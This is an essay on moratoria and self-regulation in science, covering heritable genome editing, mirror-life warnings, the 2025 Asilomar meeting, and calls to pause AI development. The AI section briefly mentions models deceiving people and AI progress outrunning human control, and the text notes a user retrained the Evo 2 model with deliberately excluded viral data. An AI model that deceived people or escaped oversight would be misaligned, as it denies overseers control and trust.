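In March 2019 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical uses of heritable editing. The signatories included Berg, whose first letter had appeared 45 years earlier; Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who had helped develop CRISPR; Eric Lander of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts; and the bioethicist Françoise Baylis.

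They asked governments, not researchers, to make the commitment. Each country would voluntarily pledge not to allow clinical use for a fixed period, and the authors suggested that five years "might be appropriate", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). A country that later wanted to go ahead would have to do three things:

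- tell the public what it planned;
- consult other countries about whether the plan was wise;
- make sure that its own society had reached a broad consensus in favour.

The proposal was clearer than anything the summits had produced, since it specified what would stop, for how long, and how a country could leave. But it had no means of enforcement, and a government that wanted to go ahead could probably persuade itself that its people agreed.

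Francis Collins of the NIH strongly supported the proposal, but Doudna criticised it. Yeager's *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing* also lists the US academies and the Royal Society as supporters, but they were more interested in writing standards. According to BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, their leaders replied in *Nature* that they were setting up an international commission. They also welcomed a separate WHO committee.

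In its 2020 report, the commission set out the tests that a method would have to pass before doctors could consider it safe and effective. It found that no method had passed them and took no position on whether countries should permit heritable editing. The WHO committee published a framework for oversight in 2021.

*Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) made the most detailed case against a moratorium. It argued that supporters would have to define exactly what was forbidden and what event would end the moratorium, and that no country could force another to join. Researchers might move to countries with looser rules, while those who stayed might avoid useful work in related fields because of the paperwork or the stigma. The paper raised similar doubts about legislation, which tends to lock in the opinions of the moment and is hard to update. The NIH had been slow to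 relax even its recombinant DNA guidelines, which were not law.

Kaan and colleagues proposed an "informed adaptive consensus" instead. Scientists, clinicians and others directly involved would agree on what was acceptable at each stage and revise that agreement as they learned more. Journals, funders, universities, biotechnology companies and fertility clinics would enforce it by refusing to publish, fund or offer work that fell outside it. Kaan and colleagues avoided the phrase "broad societal consensus" because they thought it implied that everyone could take part, when poverty and inequality exclude much of the world.

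Their plan is easier to carry out than a worldwide agreement between governments, but it relies on much the same pressures that failed in 2018. A journal can refuse a paper only after the experiment is over. Fertility clinics are better placed to help, since nobody can start a pregnancy with an edited embryo without a clinician. But a determined company would need only one willing clinician.

### How the closing statements changed

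The third summit met at the Francis Crick Institute in London in March 2023. The organisers deliberately invited patients and speakers from countries missing from the earlier meetings. Victoria Gray, an American with sickle cell disease, spoke on the first day. Doctors had treated her by editing her own blood-forming cells, and she described going from feeling that she had no future to working full time. The National Academies' *Third International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2023) shows that participants spent most of two days on such treatments and on how people in Africa and India could afford them, and discussed heritable editing on the third day.

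| | Washington, 2015 | Hong Kong, 2018 | London, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | US academies, Royal Society, Chinese Academy of Sciences | US academies, Royal Society, Academy of Sciences of Hong Kong | Royal Society, UK Academy of Medical Sciences, US academies, The World Academy of Sciences |
| Verdict on clinical use | "irresponsible" | "remains irresponsible at this time" | "remains unacceptable at this time" |
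| Conditions for going ahead | Safety and efficacy resolved; "broad societal consensus"; regulatory oversight | Risks addressed; independent oversight; compelling medical need; no reasonable alternative; long-term follow-up; attention to effects on society | Reasonable safety and efficacy; legal approval; rigorous oversight under responsible governance |
| Next step | Revisit the question regularly | Define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials | Continue discussing governance and the science |

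The biggest change came in 2018, within days of the news about the twins. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) dropped the requirement for a societal consensus. The committee wrote that public acceptance would probably vary from place to place, and that it was time to define a responsible route to clinical trials. George Daley of Harvard Medical School, a committee member, argued that such a route could help to prevent irresponsible experiments. That is possible, but by calling for one, the committee also signaled to ambitious researchers that the leaders of their field expected these trials to happen.

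The organisers of the London summit dropped the pathway. According to the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), public debate was still important for resolving "whether this technology should be used". But the organisers did not restore public consensus to the list of conditions, so a law passed by a narrow majority would apparently be enough. Campaigners from the coalition Stop Designer Babies complained that participants had hardly discussed values, and Inf'OGM agreed that the summit had focused on how to edit, with very little discussion of why.

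### Ten more years, and the companies

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (Lanphier's old group), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and a similar international professional society called for a ten-year global moratorium. The three groups had held a conference in Washington that March with scientists, company executives, patients, bioethicists and religious leaders. Bruce Levine, a former president of the international society, said that scientists lacked the tools to make heritable editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years".

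The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists the proposed sanctions. Countries would strengthen their legal bans, institutions would deny funding and academic credit to anyone who did unauthorized work, and suppliers would restrict access to equipment and materials. This was a more serious attempt at enforcement than the 2019 proposal, although the declaration has no legal force.

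The alliance represents more than 400 members, including companies that develop treatments for people who are already ill. These treatments can cost millions of dollars per patient, while one entrepreneur has estimated that editing an embryo could cost a few thousand. Its members therefore have a commercial reason to oppose embryo editing, as well as a reason to fear a scandal. These motives do not make their safety argument wrong, and independent academies had reached the same conclusion two years earlier.

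Meanwhile, companies were preparing for the heritable editing that the societies wanted to stop. In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley, California, to discuss embryo editing and related technologies, under rules that forbade them to reveal who else had attended. In August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company named after the Manhattan Project and told NPR (2025) that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". The company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics was testing its technology on cells by September. Two other startups, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, have also shown interest in editing embryos.

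The science was improving too. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported an "efficient and precise" way to edit human embryos by base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. Brown (2026) writes in *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* that it avoided the chromosome damage caused by earlier methods. *Chemical & Engineering News* reported that the technique fixed some mutations but created others. In August Smith and Hunt, who runs the alliance, repeated the call for a moratorium in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026).

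### National rules and public dialogues

No country explicitly permits anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and many forbid it. In the United States, Congress has added a passage of roughly 100 words to its spending bills every year for about a decade that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial involving edited embryos. Without the agency's permission, such a trial would be illegal. The social scientist Benjamin Hurlbut, who thinks self-regulation by scientists breeds distrust, told Undark that this rule has "held a line".

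Some companies have looked for ways around the US federal restrictions. Preventive has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States, but Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around them, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

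In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, majorities in all 20 countries supported editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Investors and entrepreneurs have cited the first result as evidence of public support, but the two results together suggest that the public has not thought the matter through.

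Sam Riedijk, a psychologist who leads the Dutch DNA Dialogues project, thinks surveys like this record reactions to the wording of a question. Her team reviewed ten years of such studies and found that participants were mostly white and highly educated and that researchers seldom asked about the values behind people's answers. Her project holds open-ended conversations in which nobody tries to convince anyone else. Researchers in South Africa have planned a deliberative study with lay people, and organisers of a global citizens' assembly told the London summit that they were aiming for mutual understanding more than agreement. None of these efforts gives its participants a decision to make, whereas Cambridge gave its residents one in 1976.

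### Safety and values

At Asilomar, scientists who disagreed about the danger could compromise on the level of containment. Embryo editing allows no such compromise, because the result is a person who will live among other people and may have children. Tests before pregnancy are limited because CRISPR sometimes edits only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can safely remove only a few to check. Researchers also cannot learn an edit's lifelong effects until someone with the edit has lived a whole life.

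People would still disagree about what heritable genome editing is for even if it were perfectly safe. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. Editing would help those whose embryos would all inherit the disease, and a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that they would account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common. David Barrett, who heads the American gene therapy society, concludes that there is no compelling medical need for heritable editing. Max Berry, a biotechnology entrepreneur, told the Berkeley meeting much the same about disease, but he concluded that the technology was "only for enhancement" and said most people in the room wanted smarter babies. More data on inherited disease would not settle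 their disagreement, because they already largely agree about the medical need.

Philosophers at the London summit disagreed about whether heritable editing is medicine. Tina Rulli of the University of California, Davis, argued that it cures nobody, because it is part of a decision to create a healthy child, and parents have other ways to do that. César Palacios-González of Oxford replied that doctors might decide to edit an embryo that already existed, and that editing could then be the only way for that child to be healthy. Their disagreement depends partly on whether an embryo is already somebody who can be a patient. This is one of the religious and ethical questions that Berg said in 2004 a meeting like Asilomar could not settle.

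Scientists at the summits still agreed three times that nobody should go ahead with heritable editing yet. The method was plainly unsafe, so both people who want it soon and people who never want it could accept that. If base editing or some later technique removes the safety objection, that agreement will probably break down. Hurlbut expects that some parents would then edit their children reluctantly, because other parents were doing it or because they wanted to spare a child from discrimination. Molecular biologists have no special knowledge of whether a society should allow that pressure to develop. In the United States, Congress currently makes the decision, and it could end the restriction in any year by leaving those 100 words out of a spending bill.

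## 2024 to 2026: mirror life and the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar

Scientists had already edited human embryos when the first gene-editing summit met. In December 2024, a different group of 38 people tried to act at a much earlier stage of a technology's development. They asked everyone not to create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. They thought creating it would probably not be possible for at least ten years.

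### Why biologists fear mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Living things build DNA from "right-handed" units and proteins from "left-handed" ones. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a warning published in *Science*, that evolution works in small steps and could not have reversed all these molecules at once. A laboratory might be able to do so. Chemists can already make some large mirror proteins and fairly long strands of mirror DNA, and biologists are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from non-living parts. If both efforts succeed, somebody could combine them to make a mirror cell.

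The danger of a mirror bacterium comes from how other organisms would respond to it, since on its own it would be no hardier than the ordinary bacterium it copied. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and mirror molecules have the wrong shapes. Immune cells normally cut up proteins before responding to them, but in experiments they have had trouble cutting up mirror proteins and have not reliably made antibodies against them. A healthy body clears the ordinary bacteria that constantly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, but it might not clear mirror bacteria. The viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria would not necessarily starve either, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no mirror form and are widespread in nature.

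Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

In 1975 the scientists at Asilomar had dealt with a frightening organism by weakening it so that it could not live outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues considered the same solution for mirror bacteria and rejected it. Researchers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, but it might evolve to live without the nutrient, and even the strictest laboratories have accidents. Their stronger argument is that once somebody had built a safe mirror bacterium, another laboratory could fairly easily remove the safeguards or repeat the method without them. Drugs or viruses designed to kill mirror bacteria might protect some people and places, but nobody could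 deploy them across the whole planet. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and co-author, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that none of them could think of a countermeasure good enough "to save the biosphere".

### From a research proposal to a warning

People had warned that mirror organisms might be dangerous well before 2024. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop on the subject, Smith (2025) cites a 1992 letter in *Science* warning that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and that people should think about this before starting. *WIRED* made a similar point in 2010, but neither warning seems to have deterred anyone.

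In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Northern Virginia to think up adventurous projects for the US National Science Foundation, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. One of their favourites was making mirror bacteria. That year the foundation awarded a $3 million grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", as quoted in Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The European Union and China have also funded mirror-life projects.

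Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological threats. Ornes reports that someone in its biosecurity group had suggested looking into mirror life. Meanwhile, the synthetic biologists were describing their plans to scientists in other fields, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* says they lost enthusiasm during those conversations. By 2024 a working group was examining the risks in detail. It included recipients of the 2019 grant, and the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had both hoped to help create mirror life.

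The group's other members came from immunology, plant and animal physiology, microbial ecology, evolutionary biology, biosecurity and the search for life on other planets. They worked in seven countries, including China, India and Brazil, and two had won Nobel prizes. Most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. On 12 December 2024 they released the warning with a 299-page technical report, as Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times*.

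Ephraim Anderson complained that the scientists at the 1975 Asilomar meeting knew too little about infectious disease, and Philippe Kourilsky complained that they included no ecologists. The mirror-life group had both kinds of expertise before it recommended anything. This probably mattered a great deal, because the danger is in how mirror bacteria would affect immune systems and ecosystems, which the people who wanted to build the bacteria did not study.

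### What the authors asked people not to do

The authors offered their recommendations as a starting point for discussion, but some were quite specific:

- Nobody should permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, even with built-in containment, and funders should announce that they will not support it.
- Nobody should make a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell.
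- Governments and others should consider monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA, and consider new laws.

They proposed no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. They also wanted most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue. Under their proposal, scientists could study how to detect mirror bacteria and defend against them, but only in an open, international setting and without making any of the bacteria.

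*Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, the magazine of France's national research agency, says the mirror-life authors recommended a moratorium. The term fits in that they would let the work go ahead if "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. The biologists of 1974 had set a similar condition, but they had also arranged a meeting for seven months later. The mirror-life authors gave no date, and it might be impossible to get enough evidence without making the organism, so in practice they were asking for something close to a ban.

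So far people seem to have complied. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research with this goal had stopped. According to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, Adamala said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) still knew of no group working on it in July.

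This has been a weak test. The researchers gave up work they could not have finished for a decade and did not need, since chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. A harder test will come if the work becomes easy or profitable. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror organisms are completely safe and asking everyone to trust it.

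### Objections

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Bernard Davis had said much the same about bacteria carrying foreign genes, and the absence of an epidemic in the fifty years since supports his argument. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would have trouble using many natural nutrients, but think that freedom from predators might more than make up for it.

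No experiment like the NIH's mouse experiment can settle this, because scientists would have to make a mirror bacterium to test it, which is what the authors want to prevent. Scientists can test how immune cells react to single mirror molecules, which would help, but they would learn little about how a whole organism would fare in a field or a river. With so much uncertainty and so little to gain, it is reasonable not to build a mirror bacterium, even for someone who thinks Ellington is probably right.

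Other critics object to the timing. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, who said that going from mirror molecules to a working organism would be "an enormous leap" and that much of the discussion was speculative. Another expert Cara asked did not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody had come close to making mirror life. The distance still to go is a good reason not to panic, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the organism would be. The scientists who wrote the warning mostly expect it to take between ten and thirty years, though George Church of Harvard, who also signed it, has said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start work using published research.

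Ellington also doubted the value of raising an alarm so far ahead. An early warning hinders little research while it covers only work that hardly anyone wants to do. It will hinder more if governments try to control the steps that come before that work, because biologists do that research for other reasons. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation set up with the scientists who issued the warning, cautioned that other kinds of bioscience might inadvertently help make mirror life possible. The article in Think Global Health admitted that it was unclear what the rules on mirror genomes and proteins should be or how to enforce them.

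### Follow-up meetings and official responses

The first international conference on mirror life took place on 12 and 13 June 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, named after Louis Pasteur, who discovered the handedness of molecules in the 1840s. Margaret Buckingham, who chairs the institute's ethics committee, said that research to create mirror life "should not be pursued", according to the institute. The organisers planned further meetings in Manchester and Singapore. ORF Middle East, a think tank, lists events at the University of Manchester and the US National Academies, and one by the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

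Many of these events shared organisers. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund was the Institut Pasteur's partner for the Paris conference, and the institute's president, Yasmine Belkaid, had signed the warning and advises the fund. The fund also asked the National Academies to hold their September 2025 workshop, where James Smith, a signatory on the fund's staff, gave opening remarks. These overlaps make a list of host institutions weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks, though there is nothing improper in them.

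The workshop is more informative because its speakers disagreed. According to the National Academies, one speaker thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk, and another thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism that could reproduce. Speakers also called for a research agenda to narrow the gap between experts' estimates of the danger.

Official bodies took up the subject in 2026. On 9 March, the UN secretary-general's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief titled *Mirror Life*. *Mirror Life* rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. It suggests a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone could cross them.

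Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) examined the politics in more detail in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the RAND Corporation. One of the ten authors, Matthew Nicotra, had also signed the 2024 warning. They take the danger as given and want the United States to promise clearly that it will not develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country is doing so. They also want it to approach China early, share its risk assessments, and avoid statements that might start a race. They consider secrecy impossible and destabilising, because the materials and skills are available around the world. Leo Szilard had hoped secrecy would keep a dangerous result from an enemy who could use it. But a mirror bacterium would probably also harm the country that released it, so every government has a reason to want the others to understand the danger.

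Kalra and colleagues also reject the idea of adjusting the rules as evidence comes in, as the NIH did with recombinant DNA. They argue that there would be few reliable warning signs, and that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. Their conclusion follows if the danger is as great as they assume. If Ellington is right, a rule that nobody can revise in light of experience could long outlast the reason for it, as the NIH guidelines did for a while in the 1970s. Neither the UN board nor RAND can make rules, so any binding limits would have to come from governments.

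### Asilomar again

Ten weeks after the warning appeared, about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", held from 23 to 26 February 2025. Mirror life was on the agenda. The organisers were Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University; Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who had signed the mirror-life warning; and colleagues at the Science History Institute in Philadelphia.

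The organisers deliberately invited groups that had been scarce or missing in 1975, such as women and researchers from China and Africa. The participants also included social scientists, policymakers, campaigners for and against genetically modified crops, and members of Indigenous groups who wanted control over the use of their regions' genetic resources. About a fifth were younger researchers, whom the organisers called "next-generation leaders". Journalists and artists also attended, and a ballet company performed a piece about CRISPR. Recordings of the 1975 debates played in the converted chapel where the debates had taken place. Matthew Cobb told Making Science Public that Janet Mertz, Stanley Cohen and Michael Rogers took part in a session called "Voices from 1975".

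The participants divided into working groups under five themes, and could move between them:

- research on disease-causing organisms, and biological weapons;
- artificial intelligence in biotechnology;
- synthetic cells, including mirror life;
- the release of engineered organisms outside laboratories;
- the future of biotechnology, including who should control it and benefit from it.

### How a statement became an entreaty

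In 1975 Berg put one text to a show of hands before lunch. The 2025 meeting covered so many subjects that participants soon realised they could not agree on even one document for each theme, according to Cobb, who attended. They instead drafted nearly 30 outline statements and spent about three months revising them online. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, any statement supported by at least ten per cent of the attendees, or about 30 people, went into the university library's public archive. Supporters had to agree to be named there.

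Twenty-seven statements passed. The organisers called them "entreaties" so that people could sign without agreeing with every line. An entreaty could appear with the support of one in ten participants, even if the rest were indifferent or opposed, and almost every draft seems to have met this threshold. Two entreaties could in principle contradict each other.

The mirror-life entreaty received well over the minimum support. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined scientists who had written the 2024 warning in declaring that mirror life should not exist "unless future research convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. That is about a third of the number who attended. It is unknown how many of the rest disagreed and how many never read it.

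The most detailed of the other entreaties, "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology", proposes technical controls. Companies that make DNA to order would keep confidential records of customers' requests and screen orders for dangerous sequences, both known and AI-designed. The paper also suggests sorting AI models for biology into risk tiers, each with its own access rules, modelled on the laboratory safety levels that grew out of the first Asilomar meeting. It acknowledges that tiers would not be enough by themselves. One working group had discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on a vast collection of genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but within a month of the model's publication a user had retrained it with such data and posted the result online. Leaving data out evidently gives limited protection when other people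 can retrain the model.

In "On Trust", by contrast, Kong (2025) reflects personally on the meeting, writing of "feelings of service and the weight of history" and a "collective bubble" formed by the participants. Two more entreaties deal with genetic engineering in conservation, including attempts to bring back extinct animals. Their authors could not agree, so they set out the arguments on each side and hoped that people would overcome their differences by working together.

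### Promises and requests

Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt analysed all 27 entreaties and sorted them into six groups: regulation, governance, release, data, research and community. Their paper, *Responsible biotechnology*, was published in *Trends in Biotechnology* on 1 August 2026. Making Science Public reports that Chemla and Voigt work hard to reconcile positions that do not obviously agree, and praises them for accepting disagreement where it remains.

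It was more critical of the entreaties themselves, drawing on a distinction from the philosophy of language between promising to do something and asking someone else to do it. The scientists of 1975 promised not to go ahead without containment, and the NIH could turn their promise into official guidelines. The signatories of 2025 asked regulators, colleagues and unnamed "future stakeholders" to act, but made no commitments of their own. On this view, governments had no promise to adopt, and no one could be held responsible if nothing happened.

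The contrast is real but overstated in two ways. Officials can adopt a request as easily as a promise if it is specific enough, as the NIH did when it set up the advisory committee that the 1974 letter had requested. A regulator could likewise adopt the proposal for screening DNA orders, whether or not the people who made it had committed themselves to anything. The scientists of 1975 also had an agency ready to use their conclusions, while those of 2025 did not.

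The mirror-life entreaty is also a partial exception. Some of the people behind the campaign had given up their own plans before asking others to do the same, but they had made that commitment in December, before the meeting. Most of the other participants had come to discuss a whole industry and had no experiment to stop, so it is hard to see what a plant scientist or an artist could have promised.

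Cernea Clark writes that the organisers planned for dissent from the outset, and Campos used his opening speech to invite participants to grapple with criticisms of the 1975 meeting. Jonathan Silberg, a bioscientist at Rice, acknowledged that some people were frustrated at not getting further, but called the meeting "the first leg of a relay race". Cobb similarly thinks the entreaties are beginnings, whereas the 1975 meeting had one limited aim that a vote could achieve.

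The best argument for this approach is Roger Dworkin's observation that the strongest opponents stayed away in 1975. In 2025 a critic could attend, refuse to sign, and avoid appearing to endorse anything. The drawback is that officials who want to know what biologists think must read 27 documents, with little indication of which ones most biologists would support. The organisers could have reduced this problem by also asking attendees to record which entreaties they opposed, which would have preserved the disagreement and shown its extent.

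### Complaints and missing subjects

Naomi Kosmehl, who works for the campaign group Save Our Seeds, attended as one of the next-generation leaders and came away dismayed. *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (Kosmehl 2025) reports that most participants worked in biotechnology and were based in the United States, wherever they had been born, and that people from the Global South attended but had no part in organising the working groups. She found that discussions kept turning into plans for winning the public's trust, while nobody asked why the public had lost it. One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". When somebody suggested refusing money from the US military's research agency, people laughed politely and one replied that there would be no projects left.

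Kosmehl arrived as a critic of the industry and may have remembered mainly the remarks that confirmed her fears, but other attendees' accounts partly support hers. Cobb heard few if any direct criticisms of the biotechnology industry or its need for profit. Abugu (2025), a younger plant scientist who found the meeting inspiring, still wrote that public engagement "must move beyond public relations". Margaret Karembu led a group on communication and described its main recommendations in an account for ISAAA AfriCenter, the biotechnology organisation she directs. They included better science literacy, simpler language and more involvement of the people who are supposed to benefit, but only the last of these would give the public any influence over the research.

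Her charge that participants cared little about unintended harm is less convincing. Cobb describes several hours of work on how to measure the environmental risks of releasing engineered organisms. Someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had such a framework, and the answer was no. The group proposed a scale of environmental safety levels. But Kosmehl reports that by the last day some participants wanted to drop "safety" from the name so that it would also reflect the benefits.

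The organisers of the first meeting had ruled out several subjects in advance. Nobody did so in 2025, but some important subjects still received little or no discussion. According to Cobb, participants did not debate the genetic engineering of human beings or gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population and could wipe out malaria-carrying mosquitoes in a region, although critics of gene drives were present. The organisers had put gain-of-function research on the agenda, but participants said little about it or about the origins of COVID-19. Cobb suggests that they were more interested in technologies with commercial uses, which gain-of-function research lacks. But embryo editing has commercial uses, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Participants may have found it easier to spend four days on subjects where they hoped to make progress.

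Cobb also noticed that participants did not discuss the Trump administration's ongoing cuts to American research budgets in the sessions. They talked about the cuts over meals and late-night beers, but he thought most of them were in denial.

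## 2009 to 2026: meetings and calls to pause in artificial intelligence

In February 2009, a panel of about two dozen AI researchers met at Asilomar to consider the long-term effects of their work. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, called the meeting and chose the site because of the biologists' 1975 meeting there.

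The panel's members had no experiment to stop, and most saw no need for a pause. In a report that August, Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, wrote that the panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and of any large-scale loss of human control. The panel wanted more research on how to predict and check what complex systems would do. Its members also suggested explaining to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

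### Puerto Rico and the 23 principles

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered about 80 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Most came from universities and AI companies, but the organisers also invited economists, lawyers and ethicists. The organisers excluded journalists and asked participants not to reveal who had said what, so outsiders learned less about the discussion than they had about the 1975 meeting.

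The participants wrote an open letter supporting research to make AI systems safe and beneficial, and attached a list of research questions. Thousands of people signed it, which was easy because it did not call for anyone to give anything up. Within days, Elon Musk, who had attended the meeting, promised the institute $10 million, and by July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams.

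The institute invited more than 100 people to Asilomar in January 2017. They were again mainly AI researchers, with some specialists in economics, law, ethics and philosophy. The organisers had collected published opinions on how society should manage AI, reduced them to a draft list of principles, and asked the guests for comments. Small groups rewrote the principles at the meeting. The organisers then polled the attendees and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of them supported.

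A 90 per cent rule gives much better evidence of agreement than the ten per cent support that the biologists of 2025 required for an entreaty, but it favours wording that hardly anybody could object to. Two of the 23 principles were that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that AI systems able to improve themselves rapidly should be under strict safety and control measures. Both turned out to address the right subjects, but neither specified the measures or who would check them. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 in a resolution that placed no duties on any company.

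Another meeting, on AI and nuclear and biological weapons, took place at Asilomar in April 2026. Biological weapons had been off the agenda there in 1975.

### The six-month pause that nobody took

In March 2023, a week or two after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. It was the first prominent request for AI companies to stop any of their work. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter listed human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA and gain-of-function research as precedents.

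No major laboratory agreed to pause. In April Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July. That month seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House, including outside security testing of their models before release, but they did not promise to train fewer or smaller models.

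The biologists of 1974 gave up the same experiments they asked their colleagues to give up. Few signatories of the 2023 letter ran a laboratory that could train a model larger than GPT-4, so most were asking other people to stop.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later gave a different reason for not pausing in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research on the models, but the letter had called for laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit. The companies could have started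 on that in 2023, and Amodei was proposing something similar in 2026.

### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable. They included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. More than 100,000 people signed it within weeks.

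The second condition resembled the "broad societal consensus" that the organisers of the first gene-editing summit had required in 2015 and dropped three years later. As in 2015, nobody explained how to measure it. The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That suggests the public would support the ban, but a poll of one country would hardly be enough to decide when to lift it.

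The scope of the proposed ban was also less definite than it looked. A biologist in 1974 knew whether an experiment joined tumour-virus DNA to a plasmid, but AI developers may not know how capable a model will be until they have built it. Somebody would therefore have to set the limit earlier, at a certain amount of computing power or a certain test score, and the signatories left that decision to others.

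### The employees' statement

Anthropic argued in June 2026 for having the option to pause. A month later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

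The first version had 1,171 signatories, and *Pacing the Frontier* later listed 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Unlike most 2023 signatories, some could have delayed a training run themselves. They wrote in the statement that they did not because every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the situation to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that no single participant was willing to stop.

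Some signatories wanted more than the statement requested. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, warned that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

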